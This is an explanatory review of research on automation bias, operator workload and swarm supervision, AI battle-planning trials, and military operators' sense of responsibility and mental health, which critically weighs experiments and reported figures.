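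Participants thought the labels mattered when the footage was poor. Their most common answer was that correct labels had helped and wrong ones had hurt. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Ignoring the labels is sensible when half of them are wrong, but if people react the same way to software that is right 95 percent of the time, they lose most of its benefit.

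### Why the results differ

The West Point and Australian results look reassuring, while Holbrook's are alarming, partly because of what people could see. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory of an image, whereas the Australian cadets could watch the stranger's hands until the end of the clip. The participants in Holbrook's study who reversed their answer had also been less confident in it (49 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs). In the nine-country survey, people switched more often in difficult rounds, and also if they had done badly in practice.

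But people sometimes follow bad advice even when they have the evidence to reject it. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions despite having accurate gauges in front of them. They were also tracking a moving target with a joystick, so each check took attention from something else, whereas the Australian cadets had only one task. This suggests that people follow bad advice when they can't check it or can't spare the effort. If so, an analyst who approves a hundred strikes a day may behave very differently from one who approves a single strike, even with the same software. This explanation remains a conjecture, because the harder rounds of the aircraft-identification test both hid more of the aircraft and increased the time pressure, and we can't tell which of the two mattered.

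Feedback about a machine's record also affects how readily people follow its advice. In *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis, Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had under two minutes to study 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. They then learned what North Korea had done. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly safe, but an AI adviser estimated a 67 percent chance of an attack and recommended striking.

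Of the people whose adviser had been reliable in all four earlier crises, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those with no adviser and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the adviser make one serious mistake. The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean that 11, 3 and 4 of them launched. The effect is large but rests on very few decisions, and Tao notes that people might have given equal weight to a human expert's advice. Still, it agrees with a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore become less likely to catch a machine's remaining errors as it improves.

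Holbrook's participants fit this pattern if people assume a machine is competent until they see it fail. They never saw the machine fail, because nobody told them the right answers. Users of real targeting software could be in a similar position, because they may wait months for the right answers.

It is hard to know how higher stakes would affect people's reliance on a machine. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they seem to have taken the simulated killing seriously. Tao thinks that real decision-makers might make more effort to check, but would also be under more stress and might have years of good experience with the machine. In the flight simulator study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more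 and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. The threat of punishment might therefore have little effect, even if a sense of duty makes people check more.

Military or professional status does not explain the pattern by itself, since the airline pilots were experts and still shut down a healthy engine. The West Point cadets may have differed from the public because they were more skilled at this task. A cadet who is good at recognising aircraft might be misled as easily as anyone else by a wrong label on a satellite image. None of these experiments tested experienced targeting staff. Their skill could protect them, but their long experience of reliable software could also make them easier to mislead.

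### Can training reduce the bias?

Skitka's second experiment remains the most direct test. It used the same gauges and map with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. The third group also had to check, but the experimenters first explained automation bias, its two kinds of error and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59.

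Explaining the bias cut errors of commission by about a third compared with ordinary instruction. Neither ordering people to check nor displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction reduced them significantly, and a second crew member did not help either. These results should worry any armed force that relies on a written rule, an on-screen reminder or a second signature to catch a machine's mistakes.

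Even students who had just been taught about the bias followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. The training made no difference to errors of omission, probably because in those cases no message appears for people to question. The students also took the test almost immediately after the lesson, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last a week or a whole deployment.

Tao's thesis suggests another method, letting people see the machine fail. One bad failure in an early crisis reduced launches to the level of people with no AI. But the practice failure and the error in the test were both exaggerated warnings, and they came only minutes apart. Soldiers would need to recognise failures they had not rehearsed. The result still supports adding machine errors to exercises, as the US Army did with its Patriot crews after 2003.

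The West Point study is weaker evidence about training, despite Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Cadets receive instruction in AI and made fewer errors than the public, but the study did not assign some cadets to training and others to none, so selection, skill or motivation could explain the difference. Within the study, people with more AI background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, although the analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military", so the result might not apply to most soldiers even if training caused it.

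If the curve in the nine-country survey reflects the effect of learning about AI, a short course could do harm by moving people who know little and are wary into the overconfident middle of the curve. The survey measured people once, not before and after a course, so it cannot show whether this would happen. Still, it suggests that a general introduction to AI is a poor substitute for practice with the mistakes of a particular system.

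Training also solves only part of the problem, because it changes the user, while CSET traces automation bias to the technical design and the organisation as well. Kahn argues that armed forces have an advantage over companies here because they can control testing, doctrine and training together. That is true in principle, but a soldier trained to check every recommendation will soon stop checking if given only 20 seconds for each one.

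Tests of training also need to include cases where the machine's advice is correct. Skitka's training experiment looked mainly at what happened when the aid failed, so a course that taught students to ignore the aid would have scored very well. Suppose that software identifies 95 of 100 vehicles correctly and an analyst working alone identifies 80. If the analyst stops listening to the software after one mistake, she will avoid automation bias but make 20 errors where the software would have made 5. With Maven, however, ignoring the software would have been better if it was as far behind human analysts as the accuracy figures reported in 2024 suggest. To know which habit to teach, an instructor needs accuracy figures for the software version and the kind of images that the soldiers will use.

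## How many machines can one person supervise?

One person can supervise many machines only if each of them needs help rarely and briefly. Armed forces want this because a few soldiers could then do the work of many. In its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, DARPA imagined small infantry units with swarms of 250 or more robots, according to Hendrickson's *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams* (2019). At the other extreme, each of Ukraine's remotely driven robots needs at least one driver. Researchers have not found a fixed limit between these extremes, but they know a fair amount about what reduces the number of machines one person can supervise.

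### Watching and taking over

People who watch for rare events notice fewer of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and a reliable machine makes it worse because its supervisor has almost nothing to notice. Situation awareness fades along with attention, so the supervisor may know that the machine is running but not what it is doing or will do next.

Machines tend to fail when conditions are unusual, so a person who takes over has to do the hardest part of the job at short notice, after a long time not doing it. The crew of the Boeing 747 that fell 30,000 feet in 1985 were in this position.

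Evidence from cars is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found partly automated driving left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. But drivers are inside the machine they supervise, so they have more personal reason to keep watching than a soldier supervising a distant robot.

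A meta-analysis of 18 experiments gives the best overview. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant the machine did more of the work or took on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The meta-analysis calculated how each outcome changed as the degree of automation rose.

| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
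|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. They measure how consistently an outcome rose or fell as automation increased, but not by how much, so +0.51 doesn't mean a 51 percent improvement. More automation usually helped while it worked and usually hurt when it broke down. The workload result is weak, since six experiments found that more automation reduced workload, two found that it increased workload, and four found no relationship.

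The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also recommended or chose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. One explanation is that people who choose the action themselves have to keep thinking about the situation, so they are better prepared when the machine fails. If so, Maven's yellow boxes carry less of this risk than its ranked list of weapons. However, the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks, because the results for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured recovery.

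In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, critics of this research, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They would rather study complex work directly and derive design principles from it. Their objection is a good reason not to apply the correlations to a particular weapon. The general direction of the correlations is easier to believe, because it matches what happened to airline pilots and Patriot crews.

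### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise while keeping performance acceptable. The usual estimate needs only two measurements:

Machines per person = (time a machine can manage alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a supply robot can drive for 120 seconds before it needs help, and each intervention takes 20 seconds. While the first robot drives alone, its operator has time to help six others. The operator then returns to the first, so the total is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 robots.

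A robot that someone has to steer continuously can be left alone for almost no time, so the formula gives a limit of one robot per person. The result also depends heavily on the surroundings. If the same supply robot enters broken ground and can run alone for only 40 seconds, the limit drops from seven to three.

Each robot works alone for 120 seconds and then needs the operator for 20, so one person can supervise at most seven. Seven robots would fill the operator's entire 140-second cycle, leaving no time to answer the radio, think about the mission or rest.

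Researchers studying the control of several uncrewed aircraft extended the formula to include two delays. A machine may have to wait while the operator deals with another one, and the operator then needs time to work out what is happening to it:

Machines per person = time alone ÷ (intervention + waiting + regaining awareness) + 1

If waiting and regaining awareness take 10 seconds each, one person can supervise 120 ÷ (20 + 10 + 10) + 1 = 4 robots instead of seven. If regaining awareness takes 30 seconds, which is plausible for someone looking at an unfamiliar street through a robot's camera, the number falls to three.

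Even the longer formula uses averages, but requests for help arrive in clusters. As a rough illustration, if each of the seven robots needed the operator at random for one seventh of the time, two or more would need help at the same moment about 26 percent of the time. In war, requests would cluster more than they would at random, because jamming or an ambush can affect every robot at once. If all seven stop together and each takes 20 seconds to rescue, the last one waits two minutes before its rescue begins, which may be acceptable if it is carrying water but not if it is carrying a wounded soldier under fire.

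The formula also assumes that operators know which machine needs them. A robot that takes the wrong road without detecting its error will not send an alert, so the operator has to notice the mistake, which becomes less likely during a long, quiet watch. Very reliable machines make this problem worse. If a robot needs 20 seconds of help every two hours, the formula gives a limit of 361 robots per person. An operator with only ten of them would get a request about once every 12 minutes and have little to do in between.

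The estimate can still help a designer judge whether more autonomy or a better display would do more for a crew. In the example with four robots, cutting the combined delays from 20 to 10 seconds raises the figure to five, as does extending the time each robot can work alone from 120 to 160 seconds. But the formula describes an average day, so an army that used it to set crew sizes could have too few operators on a busier one.

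### One commander and a hundred robots

By the simple formula, someone who spent 20 seconds on each intervention could supervise 100 robots only if each could operate alone for 33 minutes. The OFFSET programme tried to avoid this limit by having the commander direct groups of robots. According to Oregon State University, whose researchers measured the commanders' workload, a commander selected a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments to it, much as a quarterback does in American football. The robots worked out their own movements.

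In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied these commanders during field exercises at US Army urban training sites. The swarms mixed different kinds of vehicles and grew with each exercise. Commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors that recorded bodily signs of workload.

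In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that the workload estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult heat or wind. Adams concluded that one person can deploy such a swarm in a built-up area.

This is much better evidence than a laboratory task with dots on a screen, because the robots were real and some of them presumably broke down. The sensors were also important, because a commander who is overloaded for three minutes can recover before the next ten-minute rating, so questionnaires alone could have missed many of the peaks. A few minutes of overload may be tolerable in an exercise, which can continue while the commander catches up, but an enemy who recognised the signs would choose that moment to attack.

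The one person supervising a swarm may also depend on other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a swarm team in the same programme that divided its work among five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the robots' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission, and the operator commanded the swarm directly. With one person in each role, a swarm of 100 would have 20 robots per person. That would still be impressive, but an army that planned for 100 robots per person would have too few people.

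A swarm in combat will also change size as robots are destroyed or replaced. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect 34 civilians recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map, reported the colour of one that disappeared, and rated their workload from 1 to 7. One group saw the swarm grow or shrink by 2 drones at a time, and the other saw it change by 4 to 16.

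People tended to rate their workload higher after a small decrease in swarm size than when the swarm had been the smaller size all along, and lower after a small increase than when it had been the larger size all along. Hunt and colleagues think that some of the earlier effort lingers after a decrease, and that a small increase eases people into a harder task. But people may simply give a rating close to their previous one, and small changes had little effect on how often they named the right colour.

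Larger changes did affect accuracy, which fell after a big increase and rose after a big decrease. The ratings no longer showed any lingering effect, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers might use large changes to reset an operator's workload. The experiment had 34 participants and no real task, so it is weak evidence for deliberately imposing such changes on someone in charge of armed drones. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems.

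### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot who directs other aircraft already has a demanding job. In the earlier example, seven robots took up all of the operator's time. If flying and fighting take half of the pilot's time, the same calculation allows only three machines, before adding any delays.

Recent experiments have not tested where the limit lies. Scielzo and Lin's participants each directed four uncrewed aircraft, and Lyons's fighter pilots also monitored four. Neither experiment varied the number, so neither can show whether five would have been too many. One erratic drone caused extra work for Lyons's pilots, which suggests that the number of erratic aircraft may matter more than the total.

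### Battle managers and AI planners

Air battle managers direct aircraft and weapons from a control room. Much of their workload comes from deciding which aircraft should attack a target, with what weapon, and with what support. Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI tools for this work in a series of two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build a tool while battle managers sit beside them and criticise it, then everyone tries it in a simulated battle.

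In the first DASH, battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new tools, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said planning was seven times faster, with no increase in mistakes. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone used the tools second. Having half the crews use the tools first could have ruled this out.

The second DASH, in July 2025, involved six companies and a team of military programmers. Their tools ranked the weapons available to destroy a target. The third, in September, had American, Canadian and British operators and required complete plans, including refuelling, routes and support from other services. The figures for people and software in the second event come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts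 Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name). Those for the third come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | about 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | under a minute; 97% of plans viable for the best tool |
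| Reported accuracy | about the same for people and AI | best tool twice as good as people |

According to the DASH 2 figures, the software was about 400 times faster per plan. The Air Force described its accuracy more favorably than its own general did. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent.

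Subtle errors are a problem when there are so many plans to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000 of them. In practice, battle managers look at the top of a ranked list, so safety depends on whether the software ranks bad plans near the bottom. None of the published results covers where bad plans appear in the ranking.

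DASH 3 compared people and machines on unequal terms, although the result looks like a clear win for the machines. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives the most useful account. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software beforehand.

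The 97 percent also belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes people in general, so comparing best with best or average with average might show a much smaller gap. Claude had cited weather errors as an example of what went wrong in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields manually. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing plans was only one of 13 steps.

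Comparing people with software reveals little about how well they work together. A battle manager supervising the best tool would see about one bad plan in 33, the kind of rare event that people stop looking for. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. She treated them as a starting point, which is sensible if the missing 20 percent is easy to see.

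People using the tools gain much less speed than the software achieves alone. In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools from different companies to identify objects, match weapons to them and write plans. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. That is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way. But it is close to the sevenfold gain from the first DASH and far below 400-fold. People still have to read, judge and decide, so making the software even faster would save them very little time.

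The Air Force Research Laboratory collected workload data in DASH 2, but the published accounts give no figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that, after a later sprint, the laboratory's Elizabeth Frost said good teamwork with software can leave battle managers with more spare mental capacity, but it gives no numbers either. The accounts also do not report how many bad plans the operators caught, or how they coped when a tool stopped working mid-battle. The meta-analysis suggests that losing the tool would be the most revealing test, because these tools recommend actions as well as sorting information.

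### Losing the skill to take over

Someone who relies on a machine for years may be unable to do the job themselves when it fails. The US Army is again emphasising maps and compasses because soldiers may lose GPS and radio on future battlefields, according to Sampson's *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (2026). This precaution is reasonable, but it reflects commanders' fears and isn't evidence of how much skill soldiers have lost.

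A study announced in June 2026 may provide some evidence. The psychologists Steven Weisberg and Hunter Ball, of the University of Texas at Arlington, have $200,000 from the Pentagon for a year of virtual reality experiments. They will compare what people observe and remember with and without navigation aids (Seck, 2026, *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*). Ball wants to find out which design features help people keep thinking for themselves. He expects individuals to differ, and thinks someone with low cognitive ability might do best by always relying on the aid.

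The study had no results when Seck reported on it, and its design addresses only part of the problem. If people with GPS remember less of a virtual street, GPS has reduced what they learned about that route, but they might still navigate well with a map the next day. To measure lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same soldiers' map reading before and after months of using GPS, and compare them with soldiers who kept practising without it. They would also need to find out how quickly a refresher course restores the skill, because the loss matters much less if soldiers can recover it in an afternoon than if they have to relearn it from the start.

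Some operators will never have had the skill to check the software's plans. At DASH 2, the software could recommend Navy destroyers, Army missile batteries and satellites. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that this made him think of options he would otherwise have missed, but that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. The software may help him most with the plans he is least able to check. Practising his old job without it would not solve this, because that job did not involve the other services' equipment.

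## How do these machines affect operators' sense of responsibility and mental health?

A battle manager who approves an AI-written plan for ships he knows little about still answers for the result, but he may not feel that the decision was his. Legal responsibility depends on rules about whom a court or a superior may hold to account. A person feels responsible when they judge that they caused an outcome and should answer for it. Sense of agency is the more immediate feeling of having caused an action and its result, as when someone flips a switch and a lamp lights up.

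Legal responsibility, feeling responsible and having a sense of agency are different things. A commander can be legally responsible for a strike that happened while she slept, and a drone pilot can feel responsible for a death that no court would blame on him. Someone who presses a lift's "close" button just as the doors start to close anyway may have a sense of agency over something they did not cause. But law and psychology affect each other. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so ordinary intuitions about who caused an accident can influence a verdict.

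### Measuring the sense of agency

The simplest method is to ask people how much control or responsibility they felt. But cadets learn that good officers take responsibility, so they may give the expected answer. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the interval between them. In other trials, the experimenter pushes the participant's finger down on the key. People often judge the interval to be shorter when they chose to press, and the measure is the difference:

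Binding = estimated interval after a forced press − estimated interval after a free press

If the average estimates are 450 milliseconds after a forced press and 400 after a free one, binding is 50 milliseconds. Researchers have usually taken greater binding to mean a stronger sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used interval estimates to measure people's sense of agency in a flight simulator. Participants supervised an aircraft on a set route. When another aircraft blocked the way, they chose a new heading and engaged it, then estimated the delay before a message showed whether it had worked. Their sense of agency appeared to weaken as the automation did more.

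Critics doubt that the intervals measure agency. In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) re-examined a virtual reality experiment in which pressing a key lit a bulb. Participants judged the interval to be about as short when the experimenter pressed their finger down as when they pressed the key freely. For a bulb close to them, the data were about nine times more likely if the two kinds of press had the same effect than if their effects differed. Both kinds of press produced shorter estimates than a bulb that lit without any press. Perhaps people perceive two events as closer together when they believe that one caused the other, whether or not they intended it.

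Defenders of the measure can cite an early experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the brain made participants' fingers move. As *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* explains, the interval then seemed longer, which suggests that intention matters. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that beliefs about causes explain this result better.

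Interval estimates also disagree with what people report. In two online experiments by Le et al. (2026), participants who believed that an artificial partner might act in a shared task said they felt less control, but their interval estimates implied more agency. An armed force should therefore not conclude from interval estimates alone that a console leaves its operators feeling in control.

### Belgian cadets and machine advice

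The most relevant military experiments come from Belgium's Royal Military Academy. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 31 cadets play drone operators. A grid showed allied troops as grey squares and sometimes an enemy as a white one. Five allies would die if the operator left the enemy alone, but an attack could kill any allies nearby. With 20 allies at a 30 percent risk, for example, an attack would kill six on average, so holding fire was slightly better.

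Each cadet worked with three levels of help and after each one rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 when the computer only outlined the danger area around the enemy. It fell to 72 when a scale also showed the risk to allies, and to 59 when the computer instead recommended whether to attack. The level of help accounted for 36 percent of the variation in ratings that remained after removing stable differences between cadets (partial eta squared = 0.36). The risk scale made no recommendation, so cadets seem to have felt somewhat less responsible simply because a machine did a calculation.

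The cadets' interval estimates did not change with the level of help, but this is poor evidence that their sense of agency was unaffected. The experiment had no forced key presses for comparison, and it measured how far the estimates were from the true interval, which Kong and colleagues argue is different from binding.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues then tested 36 cadets and officers on a harder version in which attacks could also harm civilians and infrastructure (*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, 2025). Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice, and rated their responsibility after seeing the outcome of each decision.

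| Condition | Average felt responsibility (−100 to 100) | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 75.2 | 0.25 |
| With AI advice | 69.1 | |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 | 0.18 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 | |

Researchers would normally call these effects large because the shifts were so consistent, but AI advice lowered the average rating by only six points on a 200-point scale. The earlier fall of 25 points may have been larger because those cadets rated a whole block of decisions at once, and so may have been judging the machine's help in general.

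If a machine did part of the work, an operator who reports feeling less responsible may be describing the situation accurately. Feeling less responsible becomes dangerous if people also take less care. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers did a similar bombing task, and some of the AI's advice was obviously wrong. Having AI advice made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. They again felt less responsible with AI, especially when short of time, but their sense of responsibility seemed to adjust when the AI made a mistake. Time pressure did not make them follow the advice more often.

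People can accept advice and still make the decision themselves. *Robots in the moral loop* reports a field study in which 62 US cadets discussed ethical decisions with a robot or a human adviser. Both kinds of adviser led the cadets to think further, and those who changed their minds gave their own reasons for doing so. The paper still warns that people may shift responsibility to the machine, and it recommends that software prompt users to consider ethical principles before they decide.

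### Having a real choice

People's sense of responsibility depends heavily on whether they have a choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 civilians oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered each person all six possible actions or only four, two or one of them. The last emergency always ended in a crash, after which participants rated their moral responsibility.

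People with only one available action felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose scores did not differ significantly from each other. Based on the published test result, the number of options accounted for roughly 36 percent of the variation in ranked responsibility scores. People with one option also felt that they knew less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash.

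Everyone could also reject all the actions on offer, but they did so in less than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. When a weapon needs an analyst's approval to strike, rejecting the strike does prevent it, so the analyst has a real choice in principle, but much less of one with only 20 seconds and no other information.

A commander directing a swarm chooses what it should do and leaves the details to software. According to *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give to a computer. If that applies to swarms, a commander may know that she ordered an attack without feeling that she carried it out. Officers would find this familiar because they have always acted through other people.

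Military life may change the sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found that civilians and senior cadets had less sense of agency when obeying an order than when choosing freely, while the other groups showed no such difference. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when disobeying helped someone. Both studies used indirect measures, so the criticisms of interval estimates may apply to them. They are still a reason not to assume that soldiers would react like the civilians in the delivery-drone experiment.

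### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer". Operators who select a symbol and click a button are distant from the killing, and can tell themselves that the computer made the decision. They may then kill more readily than if they saw the victim and decided without a computer.

The Belgian ratings support the first part of this argument, since cadets felt less responsible when a machine helped. The evidence that they killed more readily is weaker. In the 2023 experiment, the level of help had no statistically significant effect on how often they attacked, although the result was close enough to the threshold (p = 0.07) that a larger sample might have found one. In addition, the lives at risk in that task were those of allied troops, whereas the worry about a moral buffer is mainly about harm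 to strangers. Computer labels also had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in the Australian cadet experiments.

In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI system in dividing money with another person gave that person significantly less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. But unlike a soldier whose unit issues her with Maven, the participants chose whether to use the AI, so people who wanted to keep more money may have been looking for an excuse.

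Physical distance is a poor explanation for any buffer. Kong and colleagues found no good evidence that people feel less agency over results that happen farther away. They compared distances of a few metres at most, so drone crews are a more realistic test. In Campbell's *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (2026), the military ethicist Jesse Kirkpatrick describes a "paradox of distance". A drone crew thousands of kilometres away may watch a man plant a bomb in the morning and teach his children football in the evening, and later take part in killing him, while a fighter pilot who drops a bomb and flies home may know nothing about the victim.

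So the buffer probably depends more on what the screen shows than on how far away the target is. A Reaper drone's camera may show its crew a person in uncomfortable detail, while a yellow box or a radar track hides almost everything about them. An experiment could test this by showing one group a target on video and another group the same target as a symbol. The Belgian studies changed the machine's advice, so they cannot separate the effect of the interface from the effect of being told what to do.

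### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the system and the people who built or bought it.

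Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they could make their own choice, knew the circumstances and were able to act on their intentions. *Meaningful human command* (2023) uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane, well-meaning soldier who loses all three because a decision system has reduced his role. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes detecting this by interviewing people about each decision, asking how much agency, ability and responsibility they felt and what affected those feelings. A designer could use the answers to find where in the process an operator stopped feeling in control, which a single rating at the end would not reveal.

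Some inquiries into the Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents concentrated on the people nearest the weapon, which gives the crumple zone argument some support. But the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown did not, and the people an inquiry blames are not always punished.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes how people further from the fighting can escape blame. Its author taught military ethics to future officers and had seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics. The simulations influence what equipment those officers will get, but they contained no civilians. If civilians later die, the consultants will have contributed too indirectly for anyone to hold them personally responsible, while a new lieutenant feels fully accountable.

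Ordinary people don't necessarily put all the blame on the operator. In the delivery-drone experiment, participants who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. Salatino and colleagues also cite several experiments in which people were willing to blame machines. This may not help the lieutenant, because a court-martial can't try software.

The moral buffer and the crumple zone can affect the same person at different times. An operator may feel too little responsibility to check a target properly, then be blamed too much when the strike goes wrong. Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly what they are responsible for, so that they do not become scapegoats. That would make blame more predictable, but it would be fairer only if overseers also had the time and information to prevent the error.

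### What drone crews report

Most evidence on operators' mental health comes from US Air Force crews who fly remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator and Reaper. People decide whether these aircraft fire, so their crews have much more control than someone supervising an autonomous weapon.

Exhaustion is the most common complaint. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in a survey of more than 800 crew members between 2009 and 2011, 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. The pilots linked it more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat. The rate was 48 percent among sensor operators on the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons, so killing cannot be the main explanation. WRVO's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011) reported that almost 30 percent of surveyed pilots had burnout.

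Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is much less common. The first three rates below come from the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014), and the last comes from the 2019 edition.

| Group | Share with PTSD or its symptoms |
|---|---|
| 1,084 Air Force drone operators who answered a questionnaire | 4.3% |
| Drone operators, according to medical records | about 1% |
| Military personnel returning from deployment | 10–18% |
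| 715 drone crew exposed to at least one traumatic event | 6.15% |

The last figure comes from a study that included only people who had experienced a traumatic event through their work, so it does not show that PTSD became more common. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2014) found lower rates than a 2010 survey did, and lower rates than those among soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan.

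Comparing drone crews with returning soldiers makes the crews look healthier, since many of the soldiers had been in physical danger. Pilots of crewed aircraft are closer to drone pilots in training and selection. Air Force medical records from 2003 to 2019 show that both groups of pilots had fewer mental health diagnoses than airmen in other jobs. Other drone crew, such as sensor operators, had a higher risk of PTSD than airmen in general. Pilots may be healthier, or they may avoid seeking help because a diagnosis could stop them flying. The gap between 4.3 percent on questionnaires and 1 percent in medical records suggests that some crew members with symptoms never see a doctor, although a questionnaire is also less strict than a diagnosis.

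Diagnostic rules may also hide some distress. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* that a PTSD diagnosis normally requires exposure to a serious threat, and that clinicians may not count killing through a screen. They report that US Army drone operators had a lower rate of PTSD than combat troops, but they could not tell whether remote work protects operators or the diagnosis misses those affected.

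*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) also found that crew members were more likely to have symptoms if they worked 51 hours or more, had been involved in more events in which bystanders died, or felt that they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. Only about 44 people (6.15 percent) met the symptom criteria, so the estimates for each factor are rough. PTSD could also have caused the feelings of responsibility, because self-blame is one of its symptoms.

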